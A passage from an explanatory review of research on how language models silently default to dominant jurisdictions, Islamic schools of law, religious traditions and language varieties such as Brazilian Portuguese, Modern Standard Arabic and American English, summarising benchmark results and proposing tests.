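State law alone doesn't explain the errors, however, because most of the law that the models cited for Los Angeles was Californian state law, and Los Angeles had the lowest error rate of the three cities. Curran and colleagues suggest that population matters. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, and a larger population probably produces more web pages about its law for models to learn from. They couldn't check this, because the companies don't publish their training data. They also noticed that California puts much of its law into a few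 large codes. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, so there may have been fewer laws to confuse. This can't be the whole explanation, as the models cited the most laws for London but had a lower error rate there than for Sydney.

These results are mainly evidence of missing knowledge, and the study could have overlooked some substitutions. The lawyers labelled each summary by whether it matched the cited law, regardless of whether that law applied in the city, so an accurate summary of a Californian law could have passed in a London answer. This probably didn't happen often, because the laws the models cited most for each city were all local. The models invented laws in only 0.5% of responses. When they made errors, the law usually existed, but the cited section did not or the summary was wrong.

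Responses that recurred in more of the ten runs were less likely to contain an error, with a correlation of −0.89. A chatbot could therefore catch some errors by running a legal question several times and warning the user when the answers disagree. This would probably work better for missing knowledge than for silent substitution, because a model that answers from American law every time would give consistent answers, and the user would get no warning.

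The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer errors in all three cities. That wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between the cities, since models could improve most where they were already most accurate.

### Questions that span several jurisdictions

Some legal questions require a model to keep two or more bodies of law apart. In *VLAIR* (2025), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested ChatGPT and three specialised legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on about 200 questions of American law. Lawyers answered the same questions without AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity for 10%.

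Fourteen of the questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on these were on average 14 points lower than on the others, but ChatGPT's average did not drop. One possible reason is that ChatGPT searches the open web, while the specialised tools often search only their own databases.

The hardest of the fourteen questions asked for a survey of the law in all 50 states. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but lost points for weak sources. So a lower score on these questions didn't always mean a tool had mixed up two states' laws.

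Vals AI also told every participant which jurisdictions to search, so the scores can't show which one the tools would have assumed. Two of these instructions named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. In one case, three of the four AI products and the lawyers identified the error and answered under the correct law. Vals AI left that question out of the results, but the answers are a small sign that AI tools can pick the right jurisdiction when the rest of the question points to it, even against an explicit instruction.

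None of these scores shows whose law a tool used when it was wrong. *CrossLex* (2026), a set of test questions on the law of China, California and Germany, could show this. It presents the same practical problem under each legal system, in fields such as family, labour and consumer law. The wrong options come from templates for typical mistakes, which include confusing two jurisdictions and swapping their rules. If a model answers a German question with the Californian rule, its choice shows which law it used. However, a model that picks the German rule from a list may never mention it in an ordinary chat.

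### Scots law, tax, medicines and building rules

The earlier examples from Scots law and tax are anecdotes, so they don't show how often people get the wrong law. In one, ChatGPT 4 wrote of "the law of the UK" in an answer about divorce. In the other, Canadian accountants had to correct American tax guidance.

Curran and colleagues' method would also work for these areas, and for places such as Quebec or the Swiss cantons. A researcher would pose the same practical problem for two places and check each answer against the local rule. To detect substitution, the researcher would also have to check each wrong answer against the other place's rule.

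Questions about medicines and building rules would be good tests of this, because many of the answers are short and definite. Suppose someone in Ireland asks how high a balcony railing must be, and the model gives a height that is wrong for Ireland but exactly matches an American building code. That match would be strong evidence of where the answer came from, which a vague paragraph about a tenant's rights would not provide.

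## Whose religious law do models give?

Religious rulings can be as short and definite as building rules, but knowing the country isn't enough to tell which ruling applies. Two Muslims on the same street can follow different schools of law, so the right answer for one may be wrong for the other. In tests, models answer questions about some schools more accurately than others. Only one test seems to have measured which school's ruling models give when the question names none, and it allowed only single-letter answers.

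Sunni Muslims, the majority of Muslims worldwide, have four major schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. The schools recognise each other as valid and work from the same sources, mainly the Quran and the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did). They agree on many questions but not all.

Suppose a woman in London asks a chatbot whether to hold a funeral prayer for her uncle, whose body is in Lahore. According to *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), Hanafis and Malikis hold that Islamic law does not prescribe this prayer, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis hold that it does.

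Both sides accept that Muhammad prayed for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. The founders of the Hanafi and Maliki schools considered this a privilege of the Prophet alone. The founders of the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools replied that two authentic hadiths support the prayer, and that anyone who calls it a privilege needs evidence. A chatbot can't settle this disagreement by looking up another fact. If it tells the woman to hold the prayer without mentioning a school, it has given the Shafi'i and Hanbali answer, and she may well be Hanafi, like most people in Lahore.

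The meaning of legal terms also depends on the school. Atif and colleagues point out that *wajib*, a word for an obligatory act, has a specific meaning in Hanafi law, while other schools use it as a synonym for *fard*, another word for obligatory. A reader who doesn't know which school's terms the model used could therefore misunderstand a correct ruling.

### How well models know each school

Atif and colleagues built FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions about worship, marriage and divorce. They took the rulings from an encyclopedia of Islamic law published in Kuwait, used GPT-4o to turn them into questions and answers, and had people check the results. Each question has an answer for each of the four schools, in both English and Arabic, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

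Six models answered the questions. GPT-4o then acted as judge and rated each answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. These are the shares of fully correct answers for the three best models, which include Fanar, an Arabic and English model developed in Qatar:

| Model and language | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 56% | 49% | 41% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 50% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
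| Fanar, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 30% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 31% | 26% | 28% | 17% |
| Fanar, Arabic | 31% | 29% | 28% | 23% |

In English, GPT-4o did much better on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. It was completely wrong on 10% of the Hanafi questions and 23% of the Maliki ones. In Arabic, its scores were lower for every school and the gap almost disappeared. Because an answer could drop to "partly correct" for adding relevant details, the scores somewhat understate how well the models did.

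Atif and colleagues say that the other models performed more evenly across the schools. In English, Fanar did, but Gemini's gap was 16 points, nearly as wide as GPT-4o's 19.

The researchers suspect that GPT-4o learned more Hanafi law because more of it is available online, on sites such as IslamQA.org, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data. They also say they know the Hanafi school best and corrected several faulty entries, so the Hanafi reference answers may have fewer errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the English answers are translations of the Arabic ones, so more accurate reference answers should have helped GPT-4o in both languages.

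Newer results make a general Hanafi advantage look less likely. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on thousands of multiple-choice questions in Arabic, including 3,200 on Islamic law. Sixteen of the models scored highest on Hanbali law and only four on Hanafi law. GPT-4o scored 84% on Hanbali questions and 76% on Hanafi ones, whereas in English on FiqhQA it did better on Hanafi questions than on Hanbali ones. The questions for one school may have been easier than those for another, so these results don't prove a Hanbali advantage either.

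Every FiqhQA prompt named the school, as in "answer according to the Maliki school". The results therefore show that models know some schools better than others, but not which school a model chooses when the prompt doesn't name one.

Some of the wrong answers may be another school's rulings. Abdelaal and colleagues report that models sometimes gave one school's ruling when the question named another, but they don't say how often. FiqhQA could help measure this because it lists all four schools' answers to every question. For example, if a model tells a Maliki to hold the funeral prayer for an absent person, its answer matches the Shafi'i and Hanbali position.

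### Getting models to admit ignorance

Atif and colleagues also tested whether the three best models would answer "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong ruling. In one prompt, they told the models to give that answer at the slightest doubt "or you will go to jail". In a stricter version, they added that the user would go to prison and pay a fine for any mistake.

With the milder prompt in English, GPT-4o never declined a question and got about 45% wrong. Gemini declined 20% and got 40% wrong, while Fanar declined 25% and got 48% wrong. In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the questions, got only about 9% right, and almost never gave a wrong answer.

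The stricter prompt's effects varied by model and language. In Arabic, Gemini still declined 90% of the questions, Fanar declined 84%, and GPT-4o declined 38% and got 30% wrong. In English, Fanar declined only 4%, fewer than with the milder prompt, and got 54% wrong. These percentages come from 12 questions per school in each language, so one answer changes a model's overall figure by about two points.

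Admitting ignorance would do little to prevent silent substitution. A model that knows all four rulings on the funeral prayer is missing a fact about the user, so it has no reason to say "I don't know", and a threat of prison won't supply the missing fact. Atif and colleagues similarly say that when a question concerns financial or social dealings, a competent system must notice what the question leaves out and ask for it.

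### Which school models choose when the question names none

Abdelaal and colleagues did test this, with 800 more questions that ask only for the ruling on some topic. Each has four options, and each option is correct for one school. One question is about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Hanafis consider the marriage valid, although the guardian may object, while the other three schools consider it invalid. The model did not see which school each option came from and had to reply with one letter.

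GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. Over 800 questions, a model with no preference would usually choose each school between about 22% and 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among the schools. The models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32% to 33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues tentatively attribute this to training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. That explanation is unlikely, because most of these models come from Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which mainly follow the Hanbali school.

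The statistics are also inconsistent. After correcting for the number of models they tested, Abdelaal and colleagues found only Claude Opus 4.5's preference significant. But a 35.6% share would easily pass the same test with 800 answers, and could fail only with fewer than about 250. Until someone explains this, the figures are better evidence that models differ from one another than of how strongly any of them favours a school.

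Choosing evenly among the four schools would not protect users. If their rulings on a topic all differ, a model that picks each school equally often gives a Maliki user another school's ruling three times out of four. Abdelaal and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to choose more evenly, and suggest that advances in reasoning may reduce the bias. But less bias wouldn't make models more likely to give a particular user the right ruling.

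The four options can also overlap. In the marriage question, the marriage is invalid in the Maliki option because a guardian is required, invalid in the Shafi'i option because the guardian is a "pillar" of the contract, and void without a guardian in the Hanbali option. A model that picks one of these three may be responding to the wording, and a woman who only wants to know whether she can marry would get the same answer from all three.

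Above all, the test requires a single letter, so it shows only which position a model picks when it has to pick one. In an ordinary chat, the same model might list all four positions or ask which school the user follows instead of silently assuming one. Wang and Suresh's demand for a single best answer has the same limitation.

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) compared several AI systems' written answers about music in Islam. Some answers prohibited it, more allowed it under conditions, and others allowed it as part of Sufi spiritual practice. DeepSeek leaned more towards prohibition, so the ruling someone gets may depend on which chatbot they use. These categories are kinds of ruling rather than schools of law, so they don't show whose law each system followed.

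### What the tests leave out

IslamicMMLU uses only Sunni sources, which Abdelaal and colleagues say excludes about 15% of the world's Muslims. It therefore can't detect when a model gives a Sunni ruling to a Shia user who didn't mention being Shia, which may be the most likely substitution. Some people avoid this risk by choosing a specialised app. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes WisQu, a chatbot that openly follows Shia thought, and notes that most other Islamic chatbots follow Sunni thought. People who choose WisQu in effect name their context, unlike those who ask ChatGPT without mentioning it.

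Two other test sets do cover Shia law. *FarsEval-PKBETS* (2025), a set of questions in Persian, concentrates on the Shia branch in its section on religion and also tests for bias about other sects and religions. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has 718 test items in English, based on 38 books of Islamic law. Seven of the books are Shia, and the rest come from the four Sunni schools and the much smaller Zahiri school. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5 scored highest, with 68% correct, and Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, with 31%.

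IslamicLegalBench doesn't test which school models default to, because its items are tied to particular books and the prompts supply the author and school. Elmahjub and colleagues also break down their main results by type of task, so a weakness in Shia law would not show. Their scoring may also hide cases where a model substitutes one school's rule for another's. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for a contract to buy goods in advance. Claude added two conditions that weren't in the reference answer, and the researchers counted both as hallucinations, as they would have counted a condition borrowed from another school.

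Some of the questions contained a deliberate mistake. One described the Hanafi work *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'* as a major Maliki book and asked what was distinctively Maliki about its method. Weaker models accepted the mistake and described the book's Maliki approach. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false premise in 86% of 51 such questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in about 8%. If models were made to name the school they follow, a wrong label would be worse than none, because a Maliki would have no reason to doubt a Hanafi ruling described as Maliki.

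Test writers usually try to remove ambiguity from their questions, which makes answers easier to score but leaves untested what a model assumes when a question is ambiguous. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) had question writers specify the source, author or school where valid answers differ. The benchmark's six books on practical law are all Shafi'i works, so a high score on that part would be little evidence of how well a model knows the other schools.

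Other question sets include some ambiguous questions. The labelling guide in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) allows for underspecified questions, such as whether touching a spouse cancels the washing that Muslims do before prayer. Shafi'is say that it does and Hanafis that it doesn't, but the question doesn't specify a school. A test that accepts only one answer to such a question makes that answer the default.

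### Christian and Jewish questions

The same problem arises in other religions, although there is less research on it. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (2026) presents a test of Christian guidance in which "tradition-flattening" is a separate category of failure. It includes answering a Catholic question as if it were broadly evangelical, or an Orthodox one from a Protestant point of view. A Catholic who didn't mention their church may not notice that an answer is evangelical if the model presents it as what Christians believe.

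Jewish law differs between Ashkenazi communities, with roots in central and eastern Europe, and Sephardi communities, with roots in Spain and Portugal. Many Sephardi Jews eat rice at Passover, for example, while Ashkenazi custom traditionally forbids it. A chatbot that says rice is forbidden, without mentioning this difference, gives the Ashkenazi rule as if it applied to all Jews.

No study seems to have measured which custom models follow when a Jewish user doesn't name one. Broyde, in *AI and Jewish Law*, asked ChatGPT 4 whether a man in a same-sex relationship may give the priestly blessing. He chose a question that almost no earlier work had directly addressed, so it tests the model's legal reasoning rather than which custom it defaults to. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether AI advice respects a user's faith, leaves disputed points of Jewish practice to the user's own rabbi.

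### Countries where family law depends on religion

In some countries, a person's religion also determines which state law applies to them. In most of India, Hindus, Muslims and Christians have different inheritance laws. Israel leaves marriage and divorce largely to religious courts, several northern states of Nigeria have Islamic courts, and the Philippines has a separate code of family law for Muslims.

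*Entitled to Property* (2021), an economics paper about child health in India, describes how inheritance law changed for Hindu women. The Hindu Succession Act of 1956 did not cover joint family property, which is mostly inherited through the male line and makes up most household wealth in India. Daughters could not inherit it. Some states later gave them equal rights if they were unmarried when the change took effect, and a 2005 amendment extended the reform nationwide.

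Suppose a woman in Mumbai asks how her share of her father's property will compare with her brother's. A model might reply, "In India, daughters have had equal rights since 2005." That is broadly correct if she is Hindu, but a Muslim daughter would generally inherit half as much as her brother.

The rule applies only to some Indians, so "in India" does not fully specify whom it covers. But she has reason to trust the answer, because it names her country. A study that recorded only which country each answer was about would miss this error.

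No published test seems to measure whether models assume that an Indian user is Hindu, or make similar assumptions about users in Israel, Nigeria or the Philippines. A simple test would be to give a model the Mumbai question four times, with the woman describing herself as Hindu, Muslim or Christian, or not mentioning her religion. If the model answered the last version as it did the Hindu one, without mentioning religion, it would be silently defaulting to Hindu law.

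### An experiment with the funeral prayer

Researchers could measure silent defaults in Islamic law with material that already exists. FiqhQA contains the question "What is the ruling on performing the funeral prayer for the absent deceased?" They would ask it without naming a school, let the model answer freely, and repeat it many times in new chats. They would then sort the answers by whether the model:

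- gave one ruling without naming a school
- gave one ruling and named the school
- set out both positions
- asked which school the user follows

Only the first kind of answer can be a silent substitution. The researchers would also ask the question once for each school, naming the school, as Atif and colleagues did, to rule out the possibility that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

The funeral prayer can't identify a school by itself, because two schools share each answer. Adding the question about marriage without a guardian narrows it down:

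| Funeral prayer for an absent person | Marriage without a guardian | Schools that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Not prescribed | Valid | Hanafi |
| Not prescribed | Invalid | Maliki |
| Prescribed | Invalid | Shafi'i or Hanbali |
| Prescribed | Valid | None of the four |

A question about group prayer would distinguish the remaining two schools. According to Abdelaal and colleagues, Shafi'is consider group prayer an obligation of the community, while Hanbalis consider it an obligation of each individual.

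As in the last row of the table, a model may follow no consistent school and repeat whichever ruling is most common online for each topic. Its user would follow a combination of rulings that no school teaches, even though each ruling is correct in some school. One question can't reveal this, so the experiment would need many topics on which the schools disagree. FiqhQA marks whether the schools agree on each question, so these topics would be easy to find.

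As with countries, a rate of silent substitution would also depend on what each user meant, and the language of the question is a clue to that. Most Muslims in Turkey are Hanafi and most in Indonesia are Shafi'i, so the same question about the funeral prayer should often get opposite answers in Turkish and Indonesian. If a model gave the same ruling in both languages without naming the school, it would be wrong for most of the people asking in one of them.

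## Which variety of a language do models reply in?

A question in Turkish or Indonesian points to one country. Other languages are spoken in many places, each with its own *variety*, a form of the language tied to a place or group, such as European Portuguese or Moroccan Arabic. In tests, most models reply in the dominant variety unless the user asks for another, and some do so even when asked. This seldom makes an answer wrong. A model does more harm when it misreads a word that means something else in the user's variety, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

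### Form and meaning

Suppose someone in Lisbon asks how to get to work while their car is at the garage, and the model suggests an *ônibus*, the Brazilian word for a bus, instead of an *autocarro*, the word used in Portugal. The user will notice the Brazilian word but still understand the advice to take the bus, so only the wording of the answer comes from the wrong country.

A model that reads a word in the wrong variety's sense can get the content of its reply wrong. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a British user tells a shopping assistant to buy red pants in medium. In Britain pants are underwear, so an assistant that takes the word in its American sense orders trousers. Such differences in meaning are common. In Portugal *propinas* are university tuition fees, while in Brazil a *propina* is a bribe. A model could usually work out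 the right sense from the rest of a long message, but a short message gives it less context.

The pants order meets all four conditions for silent substitution. The confirmation "I've ordered your pants" would look right to the user until the parcel arrived. The bus answer doesn't qualify, because the advice is correct in both countries and the user can tell from the word *ônibus* which variety the model chose.

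The variety of a language matters more when the user wants the text itself. If someone in London asks for a cover letter in Portuguese to send to an employer in Lisbon, the letter should be in European rather than Brazilian Portuguese. The wrong variety may also go unnoticed, since a user who knows little Portuguese can't tell the difference.

### Arabic

Arabic speakers grow up with their regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic later, mostly at school. The standard is the language of books, news and official documents. Nobody speaks it as a first language, so its dominance comes from prestige rather than numbers. The dialects can differ greatly from it and from each other. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) translates "I didn't see that glass of water" into the standard, Egyptian and Jordanian forms, and the three versions have no word in common.

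For *Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025), 44 researchers from across the Arab world wrote instructions about local food, history, proverbs and other topics, some in Modern Standard Arabic and some in ten dialects. They then tested whether 12 models answered dialect instructions in the same dialect. The models matched the dialect between 2.2% and 10.6% of the time and replied in Modern Standard Arabic about 90% of the time. GPT-4o matched it in 8.3% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.4%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 180 prompts. If that was the sample size, GPT-4o gave only four fewer matching answers than the two top Llama models, so the ranking means little, but all 12 models clearly failed to match the dialect in most cases.

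Robinson and colleagues had already found much the same with nine models and eight dialects. They scored each reply with two classifiers:

**score = how dialectal the reply is × probability that its Arabic comes from the right country**

Both parts run from 0 to 1 and are multiplied together, so a reply that is 0.8 dialectal and has a 0.5 probability of being Egyptian scores 0.4. A reply in pure Modern Standard Arabic scores 0 however good it is. When users wrote in dialect, almost all of the models' average scores were below 0.5. When an English prompt asked for a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects. Even a native speaker wouldn't always score 1, because neighbouring countries' dialects share many sentences. But most of the low scores came from replies in Modern Standard Arabic, not from confusion between neighbouring dialects. One of the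 researchers chatted with ChatGPT in Egyptian Arabic and needed 14 turns to get it to use the dialect.

The models understood the dialects better than they produced them. They translated more accurately from dialect into English than from English into dialect. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic judged that the instruction-tuned models wrote fluently and did what the user asked, but mostly in the wrong variety. Command R+, one of the weaker models, scored higher on dialect for every kind of text when the prompt included five examples, so it could write more dialect than it did without them. Its base version also kept to the user's dialect better than the instruction-tuned one, though partly because it repeated the user's own words.

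A newer test suggests that the largest models no longer have much trouble understanding Arabic dialects. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, each written in both Standard Arabic and the local dialect. Models had to pick the culturally appropriate next line from three options. GPT-5 was right 94.3% of the time in Standard Arabic and 94.8% in dialect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate. Several smaller models scored five to seven percentage points lower in dialect.

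Writing in the right dialect was harder. The researchers told models to continue a conversation in the dialect of a given country, and an automatic classifier recognised that dialect in 50.5% of Gemini's replies and 45.4% of GPT-5's. The best of the smaller models, ALLaM-7B, reached 36%, and several were below 10%. These figures are probably too low, because the same classifier rejected 28% of GPT-5's replies when it was told to write in Modern Standard Arabic, which it can surely do. When GPT-5 translated conversations from Modern Standard Arabic into dialect, its text was on average as dialectal as the human translators'.

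Al Kautsar and colleagues always told the models which variety to use, so their results don't show how GPT-5 replies when an Egyptian simply writes in Egyptian Arabic. Alwajih and colleagues did measure how models reply in that situation, but they tested models from around 2024, and newer ones may default to the dominant variety less often.

### Portuguese

The most detailed test of a default is in Portuguese. For *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026), two language experts wrote 74 conversations, with 203 user messages in total, on everyday subjects such as transport and shopping. The messages avoid words used only in Portugal or only in Brazil, but answers to them are likely to need such words. In the opening message of one conversation, the user says their car is at the garage and asks what other transport they could use. The question works in both countries, although *o meu carro*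 ("my car") may hint at Portugal, where the article *o* is normal, while in Brazil it is optional.

Gemini 3 Flash scored every reply from 0 (fully Brazilian Portuguese) to 100 (fully European Portuguese). The two linguists also scored 200 of these replies. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.69 between the linguists themselves. Each model's score is an average across its replies, so a score of 20 does not necessarily mean that the model wrote one reply in five in European Portuguese.

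Without any instruction, 18 of the 20 models scored below 50, and 14 scored below 25. The table gives scores for some of them, both without instruction and when the first message asked for one of the varieties.

| Model | No variety requested | Brazilian requested | European requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
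| OLMo-3-7B | 17.7 | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 17.8 | 4.2 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.4 | 4.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA-9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

The two exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and AMALIA, a model that Portuguese researchers trained for European Portuguese. Gemini was grading its own replies, but a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave it nearly the same score. Specialised training didn't always work. The small version of Gervásio, a Llama model further trained on European Portuguese, scored 12.7, and the large version scored 22.8.

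Ferreira and colleagues describe models with averages near 50 as more balanced, which may be too favorable. An average of 49 could mean that half of the replies suit Portugal and half suit Brazil, or that most replies mix the two varieties, which would look odd to readers in both countries.

A Brazilian reply isn't a mistake in itself when the question gives no clue to the variety, since most Portuguese speakers are Brazilian. The last column is better evidence of failure. When the user asked for European Portuguese, eleven models scored above 85, but five still scored below 50. Requests for Brazilian Portuguese worked much more reliably, with AMALIA the only notable exception.

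The request for European Portuguese came only in the first message, and models that followed it weakly at the start drifted further towards Brazilian Portuguese over the next two replies. Most models that followed it well at the start continued to do so, with Llama as the exception. The linguists who read a sample of the replies found that the weaker models often mixed Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. A user in Lisbon might therefore have to repeat the request during a long chat. The analysis covers only three turns, because few of the conversations were longer, so it can't show whether the stronger models would drift later.

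Some models may write Brazilian Portuguese because they know the European variety poorly. Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *ALBA*, tested models' knowledge of European Portuguese with 100 questions, including some on turning Brazilian sentences into European ones and explaining regional words from places such as the Azores. GPT-5 scored 98.3 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.5, while 13 smaller open models scored between 9.5 and 52.8.

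Models that score low on these questions can still write in the variety. Gemma 3 12B scored 52.8 on the questions but 92.9 in the conversations when the user asked for European Portuguese. AMALIA scored 48.3 on the questions and writes European Portuguese by default. Qwen3-8B did badly on both tests, so a lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation for its results. Ministral-3-14B's score rose from 17.8 to 90.7 after one instruction, so the problem was clearly its default.

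Asking for a particular variety can also change the facts in an answer. When the user requested European Portuguese, Gemma 4 31B answered the question about the car by recommending the apps of Carris, STCP and Metro do Porto, which run public transport in Lisbon and Porto. The model apparently inferred the country from the requested variety.

### English

American English has a similar position among the varieties of English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) asked ten models to answer each question in about 50 words, once in "English" and once in British English. They took the questions from two public collections, one fairly formal and one conversational, and removed any that contained distinctively American or British words.

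The method for labelling the answers compares how often short phrases of two to five words appear in the American and British parts of Google Books. A phrase that is more common in American books counts towards American English, and the bigger the difference, the more it counts. Distinctive words such as "colour" get extra weight. The method correctly labelled 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC.

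| Share of answers classed as American | Formal, "English" | Formal, British requested | Conversational, "English" | Conversational, British requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 51% | 75% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

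Across the ten models, the American share was 66% to 79% when the prompt just said "English" and 30% to 70% when it said British English. Asking for British English made little difference in three small models, including StableLM-2, whose developer is British. Nayeem and Rafiei also found a preference for American forms in training data and in the way models process text.

The figures for British requests probably make the models look worse than they are. The method has to label every answer American or British, even one that would be ordinary in both countries. A 50-word explanation of why the sky is blue may contain no distinctive spelling or vocabulary, but it could still be labelled American because a few of its phrases are slightly more common in American books. The researchers didn't report how often the method labels short answers by British writers as American, which would have shown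 how much of the 30% to 51% for the larger models is real. The comparison between the two prompts is more reliable, and it shows that a request helps.

Other varieties of English did much worse in an older study. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties and counted how many of each variety's distinctive features the replies kept. The model kept 78% of the American features and 72% of the British ones, but only 16% of the Indian, 13% of the Nigerian and 10% of the Kenyan. For Irish, Scottish, Singaporean, Jamaican and African American English, it kept 2% to 4%.

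Even the British figure overstates how British the replies are, because nearly all of the features that survived are also normal in American English. Spelling shows the difference more clearly, since British spellings appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies to them.

Native speakers then rated the replies. Compared with the American and British groups, speakers of the other eight varieties rated the replies as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message, but also about 10% more respectful. Some of these gaps may come from differences between the groups of raters, or between the letters, texts and Reddit posts used as messages. The comprehension rating is the closest any of these studies of English comes to measuring misreading, but it records raters' impressions rather than the number of words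 misread.

Telling the model to imitate the user's style didn't solve the problem. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, speakers found that its replies stereotyped them more and showed less understanding of the message. With the same instruction, GPT-4's replies showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's but were even more stereotyping. One speaker from Singapore called a reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

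### When is a standard reply a failure?

Perhaps many users write in dialect and are happy to get a standard reply. Oh and colleagues found strong support for part of this objection. They asked native speakers, linguists where possible, which features in a well-known catalogue of English grammar an AI model should use when it writes in their variety. The speakers rejected up to 90% of the features, depending on the variety. All of them said that people often use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model should not.

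Other native speakers then compared two versions of the same reply, one written with the grammar that people use themselves and one with only the features that the first group had approved. Across six varieties, speakers preferred the version limited to approved features in 81% of pairs and the other version in 4%. The preference was almost unanimous for Irish English. Speakers of Indian English preferred the limited version in only 53% of pairs, and in most of the rest they favoured neither.

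The 90% covers only grammar. The restrained replies kept local spelling and vocabulary, such as "hot press", the Irish term for a linen cupboard. The experiment shows that people don't want a caricature of how they talk. But the speakers never compared these replies with plain American English, so the results don't show that an Irish user would be just as happy with "linen closet".

A mismatch between the user's variety and the model's is not necessarily an error. Alwajih and colleagues found that 90% of replies were in Modern Standard Arabic, but that is not a failure rate, because educated Arabic speakers are used to reading the standard. But Robinson and colleagues point out that many people with little schooling are not proficient in it, and that a formal reply to a casual message sounds unnatural. None of the three Arabic studies asked users which variety they wanted to read.

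The objection is much weaker for European Portuguese and British English, which are standard varieties with their own dictionaries and school textbooks. Someone in Porto who wants a standard reply presumably wants Portugal's standard. A reply in Brazilian Portuguese gives them another country's standard and doesn't spare them a caricature of their own speech.

A fair count of failures would therefore start with users who named a variety and got a different one. The Portuguese scores after a request for the European variety, and the roughly half of Arabic replies that missed the requested dialect, come closer to measuring this than any of the figures for unprompted replies. The count would also include texts in the wrong variety for readers in a particular place, such as the letter to Lisbon, and every misread word that changes what the model says or does. If a user writes in dialect without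 asking for a reply in it and gets a correct answer in the standard variety, the model has at most missed a preference.

Matching the user's variety automatically would also cause errors, because models often can't tell which variety they are reading. Oh and colleagues gave 17 models conversations in nine varieties of English and asked them to pick the variety from a list. The best models were right about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English correctly in 33% of conversations and labelled it American in 31%. The largest Qwen3 model labelled it American in 69%, so most Canadians would still get American English if that model tried to match their variety.

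## Do models know local customs and still answer with dominant ones?

They often do. When a question names the country, models usually give the local custom, but when the user's language is the only clue, they often give another country's. Models don't know some local customs, though, and the custom they fall back on isn't always American.

In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in 11 languages to list ten public holidays. The Chinese list included Thanksgiving, Halloween and the Fourth of July, and Lunar New Year was its only traditional Chinese festival. The Arabic list had both Eids, but also Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July.

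The researchers made the same request for songs, books, mountains and other things. When they asked in English, an average of 7.3 items out of ten belonged to the culture of the language, compared with 1.4 in the other languages. This scoring is harsh, because someone who asks for ten mountains in Korean may not want Korean ones. The test also doesn't show whether ChatGPT knew the Chinese holidays and left them out.

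### The same question with and without the country

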